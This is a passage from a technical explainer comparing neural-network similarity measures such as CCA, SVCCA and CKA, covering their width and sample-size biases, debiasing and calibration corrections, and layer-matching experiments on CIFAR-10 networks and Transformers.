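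With no penalty, both fractions equal 1 and the sum is the same as in CCA. When κ is much larger than every λ, each fraction is close to λ/κ. Normalising the score then cancels the κ's and leaves linear CKA. A very large penalty on *X* with none on *Y* gives linear regression. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) also notes that linear CKA resembles a fully regularised form of CCA.

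If we normalise as in CKA, the example gives 0.80 in case A and 0.20 in case B when κ = 1 for both layers, and 0.99 and 0.01 when κ = 10. The normalisation needs care because none of the three divisors that Kornblith and colleagues consider recovers all of CCA, regression and CKA exactly in every case.

They decided against using canonical ridge to explore networks because it requires choosing κ. Choosing it by cross-validation (testing the fit on held-out inputs) takes a lot of computation and gives an answer that depends on the number of inputs. A penalty chosen to improve predictions on new inputs would also make it less clear what "similar" meant. Linear CKA avoids the choice by fixing the weighting at one end of the scale, which is reasonable only if a component's variance is a good measure of its importance.

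### Should a measure ignore linear changes?

Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that would stay the same under any invertible linear change to a layer, so that they could compare layers and architectures whose neurons have no natural alignment. Kornblith and colleagues explain the reasoning, which they credit to Raghu and colleagues. Suppose the next layer computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, where *X* holds the current layer's activations, *W* the next layer's weights and β its offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Replacing *X* with *XA*, for an invertible matrix *A*, and *W* with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product *XW* unchanged, so the output is the same for every input. For example, a network could shrink one neuron's activations to a tenth and multiply the weights applied to them by ten. A change that the next layer can completely undo does not seem to justify a lower similarity score.

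Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes affect training. In a linear model, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data, the solution depends on the scale of each direction. They cite similar results for infinitely wide networks, and take the popularity of batch normalisation as practical evidence that scale matters. Large weights can compensate for a weak direction in a trained network, but training might never have produced those weights if the direction had been weak from the start.

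They also argue that the large components recur across seeds. Besides the plots of the first two components described earlier, they multiplied each principal component of a layer in one network by the other network's table of dot products. Multiplying a component by its own network's table stretches it without rotating it. The other network's table had nearly the same effect on the largest components, but not on the rest. The networks agreed on a number of components well below the layer's width. In the layer just before the class scores, it was about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. CCA on the full layer would average these few agreements with many disagreements.

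Distances between inputs depend mostly on the large components, so they too are similar across seeds. Kornblith and colleagues argue that these distances are meaningful because methods such as style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, use them successfully. They also object on practical grounds that a measure with Raghu and colleagues' invariance gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

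"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and reflection, which includes renumbering the neurons. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians, then training on rotated activations produces the same range of outcomes as training on the originals. The measure should also ignore scaling of the whole layer, but not rescaling of individual neurons. Any invertible linear change is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection, so a measure that ignored both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons would ignore every invertible linear change, which the paper argues against. CKA therefore has to respond when a single neuron changes scale, even if the next layer compensates exactly.

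Raghu and colleagues' argument is about what a trained network can compute, while Kornblith and colleagues' is about which layers training tends to produce. The latter seems more relevant to matching layers across seeds, because a measure needs to pick out whatever recurs from one training run to the next. But networks may still use the small components, even though the large ones recur. Researchers also haven't agreed on which invariances a measure should have. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite several recent evaluations in which measures with different invariances led to qualitatively different conclusions.

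### The dispute in terms of readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect the two weightings to what a later layer could extract. They imagine a target *z*, which assigns a number to each input, and a readout that tries to reproduce it from a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. The best weights *w* maximise

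$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^{\top}Xw - \frac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}Gw,$$

where *G* sets the cost of the readout. They build the best readout from each layer for the same target, measure how far the two agree, average over many targets, and normalise. If the cost depends on the size of the weights, the result is linear CKA. If it depends on the size of the readout's output, the result is the mean squared CCA correlation, for layers of equal width. A mixture of the two costs gives a score in between, much like canonical ridge.

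In the example with variances 100 and 1, a penalty on the weights makes the small component hard to read. The readout for a target along the large component is 100 times as strong as for one along the small component. If only the output is penalized, the two readouts are equally strong. Preferring CKA to CCA therefore amounts to assuming that whatever reads the layer is penalized for large weights.

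The average covers targets that vary independently from input to input, so it favours no particular task. But one of a real network's tasks might depend entirely on a small component. In case A, the layers would then have a CKA of almost 1 but share nothing that task depends on.

### What a high or low CKA implies

Linear CKA is a stricter test than a linear fit. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if linear CKA is close to 1, then one layer can be brought close to the other by a rotation or reflection and a single change of scale, provided the first layer is no wider than the second. This is a scaled form of the Procrustes fit. A good ridge fit follows. Ridge regression normally penalises large weights, but their proof allows the fit to use any linear map plus a constant, which includes the rotation. If *c* is the CKA and *K* is the target layer's centred table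 of dot products, their bound on the share of the target's variance left unexplained works out as

$$1 - R^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2r(1-c)}\;\frac{\lVert K\rVert_F}{\operatorname{tr} K},$$

where *r* is the number of independent directions in which the two tables still differ after rescaling. In case A, *r* is 2 and the bound guarantees that a linear fit explains at least 98% of the variance. The true figure is 99%. The guarantee weakens quickly, however. If CKA were 0.9 and the other quantities stayed the same, it would fall to about 37%. It also applies only to linear CKA, since an RBF score of 1 need not imply any linear relationship between the layers.

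The reverse does not hold. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers from the same two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One layer has *M* copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and *M* of the second. Each layer predicts the other perfectly, and with suitable weights on the copies both networks compute the same function. But the variances are in the ratio *M* to 1 in one layer and 1 to *M* in the other, so

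$$\operatorname{CKA}_{\text{linear}} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

CKA is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. A low CKA therefore does not rule out a perfect linear relationship between two layers.

CCA without truncation gives 1 for every *M*, and SVCCA with a 99% variance threshold also gives 1 for ten copies. With a hundred copies, however, the repeated feature holds just over 99% of each layer's variance. SVCCA then keeps only the first feature in one layer and only the second in the other, so its score drops to 0.

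## How do layer width and the number of examples distort the scores?

Two unrelated layers can still get a high similarity score if they are wide and the researcher has run too few inputs through them. Beyond a certain width, CCA gives the same score whatever the layer has learned. CKA has a similar but milder bias, whose size depends on how evenly the variance spreads over a layer's directions.

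### When all wide layers score the same

Kornblith and colleagues prove the result for CCA as a theorem about any measure that ignores invertible linear changes. Let *X* and *Y* be two layers' tables with *n* rows and *p* columns each, and suppose that both have rank *n*, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if *p* is at least *n*. Let *s* be a measure whose score stays the same when we multiply its first table by any invertible matrix. Then *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*) for every third layer *Z*. The proof takes five steps:

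1. The rows of *X* are *n* independent vectors in a space of *p* dimensions. Add *p* − *n* more rows, independent of each other and perpendicular to the rows of *X*, to make a square, invertible matrix *X*′.
2. Extend *Y* to *Y*′ in the same way.
3. Let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. This is invertible, because it is a product of invertible matrices.
4. Since $X'A = Y'$, the top *n* rows give $XA = Y$.
5. The measure ignores *A*, so *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*XA*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*).

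Centring makes every column sum to zero, which lowers the highest possible rank to *n* − 1, but the same argument applies to any two layers that reach that rank.

A layer with this many independent neurons can reproduce any centred list of *n* responses as a weighted sum. Its subspace therefore contains the subspace of every other layer, and all the canonical correlations equal 1. CCA gives the same perfect score to a trained layer, an untrained layer and a table of random numbers.

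Convolutional layers can have more features than there are examples. In the small network that Kornblith and colleagues used for their main test, the first two layers each have 16 filters on a 32-by-32 grid, or 16,384 features. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so CCA could not distinguish either layer from noise with that set. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images when they compared CKA with CCA-based methods. They point out that some networks have layers with more features than their training set has examples, and they find it unnatural that a similarity measure could need more examples than training did.

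### What truncation rescues

The theorem does not apply directly to SVCCA, which is only partly invariant to such changes. Truncation avoids the problem if it leaves far fewer directions than inputs, but the 99% rule does not guarantee this. In a layer with 16,384 directions, the rule keeps about 60 if the variance of the *i*-th direction is proportional to 1/*i*², but about 14,800 if it is proportional to 1/*i*. For a very wide table of pure noise, the rule keeps about 99% of the available directions, so SVCCA gives two such tables a score close to 1.

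Gröger and colleagues found that width had little effect on SVCCA's score for unrelated data, but their version reduces every layer to a small, fixed number of directions. Fixing the number controls this chance score better than a variance threshold does, but it discards any structure the layers share outside those directions.

### Chance scores for unrelated layers

Below the width at which the theorem applies, the bias grows gradually. Suppose two layers contain independent Gaussian noise, with widths *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ < *n*. After centring, each direction of the narrower layer is a random unit vector in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The wider layer spans *p*₂ of those dimensions, so on average it captures a fraction *p*₂/(*n* − 1) of the vector's squared length. The mean squared canonical correlation is the average of these fractions:

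$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2_{\text{CCA}}\right] = \frac{p_2}{n-1} \approx \frac{p_2}{n}.$$

The width of the narrower layer cancels out. The mean correlation is higher than the mean squared correlation, because a correlation between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. For SVCCA, the number of retained directions replaces the width.

The chance score of linear CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances:

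$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda^i\right)^2}{\sum_i (\lambda^i)^2}.$$

*d* equals *p* if all *p* directions have equal variance, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. The two-neuron layer from the earlier example, with variances in the ratio 36 to 4, has an effective dimension of 1.22. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the participation ratio in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*.

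Write *T* for a layer's total variance and *S* for the sum of its squared variances. For independent Gaussian layers, the numerator of linear CKA, $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$, averages $(n-1)T_XT_Y$. The squared self-score $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ averages $(n-1)(nS_X + T_X^2)$, and likewise for *Y*. Dividing one average by the square root of the product of the other two, and substituting $T^2 = dS$, gives

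$$\operatorname{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1 d_2}{(n+d_1)(n+d_2)}}.$$

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes nearly the same formula from earlier statistical work, with the width in place of *d*.

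The two formulas give very different results for wide layers with a few dominant directions. The table shows the chance scores for two unrelated layers of 16,384 features each:

| Variance in each layer | Inputs | CCA (mean squared correlation) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 50,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Effective dimension of 20 | 50,000 | 0.33 | 0.0004 |
| Equal in all directions | 10,000 | 1 | 0.62 |
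| Effective dimension of 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.002 |

The 99% rule can fail where CKA succeeds, as it does for the layer whose variances fall as 1/*i*. This layer has an effective dimension of about 64, so two such layers would have a CKA of about 0.001 by chance with 50,000 inputs. Under the 99% rule, SVCCA keeps 14,800 of the layer's directions, so its chance score is about 0.30.

### Why wide layers attract false matches: a derivation

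The chance scores suggest how width could mislead the matching test. What follows is a derivation for idealised data, not an experimental result.

Suppose a layer of network A and its true partner in network B each have 64 features. They share ten directions exactly, and their other directions are unrelated. (Kornblith and colleagues estimated a shared subspace of about ten dimensions for a layer of this width.) With 50,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation between the partners is about 10/64, or 0.16. An unrelated layer of B with 16,384 features scores 0.33, so matching by CCA gives the wrong layer. The true partner would have to share at least 21 of the 64 directions to score higher.

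Linear CKA gives the right layer the higher score in this case. If every direction has equal variance, the true partner scores about 0.16 and the wide layer 0.02, because CKA divides by the self-scores of both layers. If the ten shared directions hold most of the variance, the partner's score approaches 1, while a noise layer's score falls with its effective dimension. CKA still tends to give higher scores to layers with a high effective dimension, but the effect is negligible when *n* is much larger than *d*.

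Under CCA, the bias mainly affects the narrower layers of A. For A's widest layer, every candidate in B that is no wider has the same chance score. In a Transformer whose sublayers all have the same width, width should not make untruncated CCA favour any of them. Real layers respond to the same images, so they are never wholly unrelated, and the derivation alone cannot establish why a measure failed on a particular network.

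### The bias in CKA and its correction

CKA's bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of similarities between inputs. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals add to the score even if the layers are unrelated. With many features and few inputs, random activations are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are much smaller than the diagonal ones and both tables are close to multiples of the identity matrix.

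Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of features, even though the tables were unrelated. By the formula above, the chance score is 0.07 at 10 features, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. It approaches 1 only if both tables have far more features than inputs.

The correction sets the diagonals to zero and then centres each table in a way that allows for the missing entries. If $a_{ij}$ are the entries of a table after its diagonal has become zero, the centred entries for *i* ≠ *j* are

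$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}.$$

The diagonal stays at zero. Multiplying matching entries of the two tables, adding the products and dividing by *n*(*n* − 3) gives an unbiased estimate of HSIC. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is still biased, as Chun and colleagues point out, but the bias is usually small. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative. In the four-input example where linear CKA was 0.82, debiased CKA is 0.59, though four inputs are far too few for a reliable score.

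Murphy and colleagues found that the correction changed which network layers appeared to correspond to which brain areas. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, using 720 images for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. As controls, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, or replaced them with random numbers. Ordinary CKA gave high scores to the random numbers, and its scores for the real recordings were similar to those for the shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and for the real MEG data, and slightly positive for several brain areas in the real MRI data. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of such networks and later areas resemble the upper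 layers.

Shuffled recordings scored lower than random numbers in the same test. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data. A simpler explanation is that real recordings probably have a lower effective dimension. They concentrate their variance in fewer directions than independent random features do, so their chance score is lower. This would also explain why giving the random features the means and standard deviations of the real ones made no difference, since the features were still independent.

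### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. They shuffle the rows of one table, which destroys the pairing of inputs but leaves each layer's own structure intact, and compute the score again. Repeating this gives the distribution of scores that the two layers would get by chance. If τ is its 95th percentile (calculated with the real score included) and the maximum score is 1, the calibrated score is

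$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07 if τ is 0.25, but 0.29 if τ is 0.02. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. SVCCA is slower because each shuffle requires a new decomposition. In their tests, calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA.

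Calibration also matters when two layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, ordinary linear CKA tends to 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true similarity. Even two layers with a true CKA of 0.25 would score close to 1 if they were wide enough.

Picking the best of many scores also inflates the result. The highest of 100 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten, so a deep network can seem to contain a better match just because it has more layers to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, take the maximum again, and compare the real maximum with those from repeated shuffles. Calibrating each pair of layers separately did not remove the inflation.

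They applied the method to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Their 204 pairs of models processed 1,024 images with matching texts, and some models had eight times as many features as there were inputs. For each pair, they took the highest score across layers and correlated it with the language model's capability. They also tested a neighbour-based measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Its chance level is 10/1023, or about 0.01, regardless of layer width.

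| Measure | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that after calibration, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement about neighbours remains. SVCCA also lost its upward trend, in a smaller set of models. The 0.65 for debiased CKA suggests that debiasing alone does not correct for picking the best layer. The 0.45 that remains for linear CKA is harder to dismiss than their summary implies, although the trend for debiased CKA fell to zero. The similarity itself also remained, with all 204 pairs still scoring significantly above chance.

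### Recording only some of the neurons

Recording too few neurons lowers CKA, whereas using too few inputs inflates it. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* attributes the drop to changes in the principal components. When researchers record only a sample of a layer's neurons, the sample's components differ from those of the full layer. The largest components change least, while a component whose variance is too small for the sample size mixes with the others until it can no longer be identified. The study confirmed this on an image classifier by randomly projecting its layers onto fewer and fewer dimensions. CKA between the full layer and its reduced version fell well below 1 when few dimensions remained. SVCCA restricted to ten components also fell when the study compared different representations.

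Debiasing for the number of inputs does not help with this. Chun and colleagues show that if a researcher samples $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ neurons from two layers, the input-corrected score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{d_1-1}{Q_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{d_2-1}{Q_2}\right)}}.$$

When 200 neurons are sampled from each of two perfectly aligned layers, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1 if the layers have an effective dimension of 300, and about 0.91 if they have an effective dimension of 20. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for sampling both neurons and examples. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* instead estimates the full layer's components by assuming that their variances follow a power law, but this recovers only the leading components.

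These corrections matter most for brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every neuron of an artificial network. But sampling features from a wide convolutional layer to save memory lowers the scores of high-dimensional layers more than those of others, and this could change which layers match.

### Noise and the size of the training set

The number of training examples can also affect similarity, but by changing the networks rather than distorting the measurement. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained networks on independent noisy datasets and compared them with their own neighbour-based measure, not with CKA or SVCCA. Cleaner training data consistently made the networks more alike, but more training data did not always do so. Similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where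 a network has just enough capacity to fit its training set exactly.

Umar and Laio derived the correlation between two learned representations for a simple linear network. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the input dimension. When the signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is about 0.17 at α = 0.5, zero at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. They also found that networks with lower test error were not always more alike. A low score between two copies of a network may therefore reflect a real difference caused by noisy or scarce training data, and running more inputs through the trained networks would not remove that difference.

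### Checks before trusting a match

Shuffling the inputs is the most useful check. A researcher can apply the same random reordering of the inputs to every layer of network B and recompute the matching table. The shuffled scores should be small compared with the gap between the best and second-best layers in the real table. If they are not, and the best shuffled matches are mostly the widest layers, width may be driving the real matches too. In a language model, neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the shuffle should move whole texts or otherwise preserve their grouping, as Gröger and colleagues advise for clustered data. Shuffling will not reveal whether two layers match only because the inputs themselves are similar.

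Changing the number of inputs, *n*, is a way to test for the same bias without shuffling. Each time *n* halves, the chance score of CCA doubles until it reaches 1, while debiased CKA should stay roughly constant. If a match changes with *n*, interpreting it requires more inputs or a corrected measure.

Papers should report *n*, the width *p* of every layer, the number of directions SVCCA kept, and whether CKA was debiased. Without these details, readers cannot work out what score two unrelated layers would have received. Murphy and colleagues note that earlier studies using CKA to compare networks with brains did not specify that they had used the debiased version.

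## Which measure finds the corresponding layer in convolutional networks?

On small convolutional networks, CKA almost always finds the corresponding layer, while SVCCA does hardly better than guessing. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, each from a different seed, and ran the matching test on every pair. The networks classified 89.4% of images correctly on average.

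The test leaves out the output layer, so nine layers remain. Kornblith and colleagues computed the scores on the training images and, for SVCCA, kept the components that explain 99% of the variance. For linear regression and PWCCA, they added the scores from comparing each pair of layers in both orders. Each accuracy in the table summarises 810 picks, one for each of the nine layers in each of the ten networks, matched against each of the nine other networks.

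| Measure | Matching accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 |

Random guessing would find the corresponding layer 11.1% of the time. SVCCA does slightly worse than that with the mean correlation and slightly better with the mean squared correlation. Linear CKA picked the wrong layer about six times out of 810. These picks are not independent, because they all involve the same ten networks. Kornblith and colleagues therefore compared the measures with a jackknife test, which repeats the calculation with part of the data left out. But the gap between SVCCA and linear CKA,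 more than 80 percentage points, is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

RBF CKA does worse at the narrowest bandwidth, probably because it then depends almost entirely on close neighbours. If the bandwidth shrank further, each input would resemble only itself, both layers' similarity matrices would approach the identity matrix, and every pair of layers would score close to 1.

### Why width misleads CCA

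The nine layers differ greatly in size. The network halves the resolution of the image twice, loses a border of pixels in layer 7, and finally averages each filter over the whole image:

| Layers | Filters | Grid | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16 | 32 × 32 | 16,384 |
| 3–5 | 32 | 16 × 16 | 8,192 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 4,096 |
| 7–8 | 64 | 6 × 6 | 2,304 |
| 9 (average pooling) | 64 | 1 × 1 | 64 |

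The relation that Kornblith and colleagues derive between CCA and the CKA of whitened layers shows how these sizes can outweigh what the layers have learned:

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \operatorname{CKA}(Q_XQ_X^{\top},\, Q_YQ_Y^{\top})\,\sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_1}}.$$

*p*₁ is the width of the narrower layer and *p*₂ the width of the wider one. Corresponding layers have the same width, so the factor is 1 for them. For the pooling layer and the first layer, it is √256 = 16. Whitened CKA can't exceed 1/16 for such a pair, because its normalisation penalises a difference in width. CCA removes this penalty, and wide layers also score highly under CCA by chance, so the early layers of network B have an advantage as matches for every narrow layer of network A.

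CCA could also mismatch the widest layers of A, by pairing them with narrow layers of B. When it compares the first layer of A with the first layer of B, it averages over 16,384 directions, many of which the two seeds may not share. When it compares the first layer of A with B's pooling layer, it averages over only 64. If CCA picks wide layers for narrow ones and narrow layers for wide ones, nearly every pick is wrong. This may be why CCA with the mean correlation gets only about 11 picks right, when guessing would get 90, but this explanation is inferred from the widths, and Kornblith and colleagues do not report it.

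PWCCA gets 90 picks right, to the precision of the table, which is the number it would get if it matched every layer of A to the same layer of B. Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on Transformers, whose sublayers all have the same width, and every version of CCA did far better than chance. This supports the view that width causes much of the trouble in the convolutional network.

### What weighting and normalisation add

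Linear HSIC uses the same variance weights as linear CKA but does not divide by the self-scores. Its accuracy is only 22.2%, probably because it gives higher scores to layers with a large total variance. Batch normalisation gives the features of a layer roughly comparable variances, so the total probably grows with the number of features, and the first two layers have the most features. If linear HSIC matched these two layers correctly and matched every other layer to one of them, its accuracy would be exactly two in nine, or 22.2%.

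Linear regression weights CCA's overlaps by the variance of the layer being predicted, which raises the accuracy of finding the corresponding layer from 10.6% to 45.4%. It is still biased towards wide predictors, because its chance score rises with the predictor's width, as CCA's does.

CKA therefore seems to need both its variance weighting and its normalisation. These rows don't fully separate the two effects, because regression weights by one layer's variance at a time and also uses its own normalisation. Running the test with CKA on whitened layers would help separate them, since it would remove the variance weights but keep CKA's normalisation.

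The nine layers have five different widths. Matching layers by width alone, and choosing at random among those of equal width, would give the right answer in 5/9 of cases on average, or 56%. Linear regression and every version of CCA and SVCCA score lower than this. Linear CKA scores much higher, so it must also distinguish layers of equal width.

### Other SVCCA thresholds

Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of other thresholds for SVCCA, and none revealed the order of the layers, so the 99% threshold does not explain SVCCA's result. This may be because SVCCA gives equal weight to all the directions it keeps. A high threshold keeps many directions that differ between seeds. A lower one removes some of these, but the number of directions kept can still vary between layers, and a layer that keeps more still has an advantage.

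This agrees with the seed comparison by Raghu and colleagues, in which SVCCA gave the middle layers low scores. CKA matched the middle layers of a similar network too reliably for them to have little in common, so it is doubtful that the layers Raghu and colleagues compared had learned different things.

However, a layer's best match in another network may not be very similar to it. The matching test shows that SVCCA misses the correspondence between layers, but the results of Mehrer and colleagues suggest that corresponding middle layers may still differ considerably.

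### Repetitions by other researchers

Kornblith and colleagues designed the test and also proposed the measure that did best on it, so independent repetitions matter. In the most detailed one, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the eight residual blocks in each, so guessing would find the right block 12.5% of the time. They computed the scores on test images, which the networks had not seen in training. They also checked whether each measure could match a block to itself within a single network.

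| Measure | Between networks (%) | Within one network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 12.50 | 100 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 19.17 | 100 |
| Linear CKA | 96.11 | 100 |
| Stitching, trained on the task | 35.28 | 63.75 |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 92.50 | 100 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 66.39 | 100 |

Linear CKA again scores far higher than PWCCA, which is again exactly at chance. PWCCA correctly identifies every block within a single network, so it fails only between networks with different seeds.

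The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Balogh and Jelasity compute it as

$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_*,$$

where *A* and *B* are the centred representation matrices and the last term is twice the sum of the singular values of $B^{\top}A$. This formula does not rescale the layers to a common size. If two layers have little in common, the distance is close to the sum of their sizes, and the candidate with the smallest activations wins. The low accuracy may thus come partly from scale, as it does for linear HSIC.

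The other three rows use a linear map plus a constant to turn one network's activations into a substitute for the other's. Stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through such a map, which Balogh and Jelasity train to make the combined network classify well. The similarity score is the combined network's accuracy relative to that of the intact one. This score is a poor guide to correspondence, since more than a third of the blocks do not match themselves. Balogh and Jelasity found that the trained map often produces activations unlike any that normally occur in the receiving network, but that still produce the right answer.

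Direct matching uses least squares to bring the map's output as close as possible to the other network's activations. The score is either the remaining error or the accuracy of the stitched network. Using the error gives 92.5%, close to CKA, although direct matching is a form of linear regression, which achieved only 45.4% in the test by Kornblith and colleagues.

The results likely differ in part because the two studies treated image positions differently. Balogh and Jelasity apply the same map at every position, after resizing the grids if necessary, so they need one weight for each pair of filters and can use every position as an example. A regression on flattened layers needs a separate weight for each combination of filter and position. Its poor result may therefore be due more to the large number of columns in the flattened data than to linear prediction itself. This is only a plausible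 explanation, because the networks and fitting procedures also differ. Using one column per filter might improve SVCCA's matching too, but Balogh and Jelasity did not test SVCCA.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In the averaged results, each layer was most similar to its corresponding layer under both CKA and the paper's own variant of CKA. Averaging can hide misses in individual pairs of networks, so this does not mean accuracy was 100%.

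Researchers have since used the test to evaluate new measures. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) tests whether topological measures can identify layers, using ten copies of All-CNN-C, the nine-layer network on which Kornblith and colleagues modelled theirs. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) also counts how often a measure finds the right layer in an independently trained model.

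The repetitions make it unlikely that CKA's result depends on one architecture or on the researchers who proposed the measure. They provide less evidence against SVCCA, because the only figures here for how accurately SVCCA matches layers in convolutional networks come from Kornblith and colleagues. All the networks in the repetitions were also trained on the same dataset of small photographs.

### What CKA may be recognising

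CKA could find the right layer partly because corresponding layers spread their variance in similar ways. The inequality that Kornblith and colleagues use to normalise canonical ridge also sets a limit on linear CKA:

$$\operatorname{CKA}_{\text{linear}} \le \frac{\sum_i \lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_Y^i)^2}},$$

with the variances of each layer in descending order. If one layer has two components with variances 100 and 1, and another has two components of equal variance, their CKA is at most 0.71, even if both layers contain exactly the same two directions. Two layers at the same position in identical architectures probably have similar variances, so their limit is close to 1.

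The score depends on how much the directions overlap as well as on how similar their variances are, so similar variances alone don't produce a match. But neighbouring layers may contain much the same directions, and then the candidate layer with the most similar variances tends to score higher. Some of the similarity in variances could come from the architecture rather than from training.

Untrained networks would be a good control for this, because if their layers also matched at 99%, the test would provide little evidence about learned roles. In their appendix, Kornblith and colleagues use CKA to compare layers within an untrained 18-layer network, between untrained networks with different seeds, and between untrained and trained networks. They report that trained networks are much less similar to untrained networks than to one another, so training clearly changes what CKA measures. But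 they present these comparisons as heat maps and do not give a matching accuracy for pairs of untrained networks.

CKA detects similarities in how layers represent images within a class, not only how well each layer separates the ten classes. Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA separately for the images of each class, in networks with ten layers, and averaged the results. The averages were similar to the scores for all the images together.

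Corresponding layers could be harder to find in deeper networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a related network until it was eight times as deep, and used CKA to show that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last layer. When they trained a classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. When many layers hold nearly the same representation, small differences between seeds could determine which layer scores highest. High accuracy on nine distinct layers therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on 66 layers that partly repeat one another.

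The matching test also considers only the layer rated most similar. Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi includes a test that uses the whole ordering, checking whether similarity falls steadily as layers get further apart. PWCCA does poorly on this test for ResNet-18, which agrees with its failure to match layers there. But it does well for the language model BERT and for GraphSAGE, a network that processes graphs, so its failure on convolutional networks does not extend to every architecture. Linear CKA's accuracy also depends on the architecture, falling from 96% to 35% when Balogh and Jelasity repeated their matching test on small vision Transformers.

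## Which measure finds the corresponding sublayer in Transformers?

On Transformers, every measure that Kornblith and colleagues tried finds the corresponding sublayer far more often than chance, and linear CKA often does worse than SVCCA. These results are in the appendix of the paper that proposed CKA. The usual summary of that paper is based on its results for convolutional networks, where CKA scored 99.3% and SVCCA barely beat chance.

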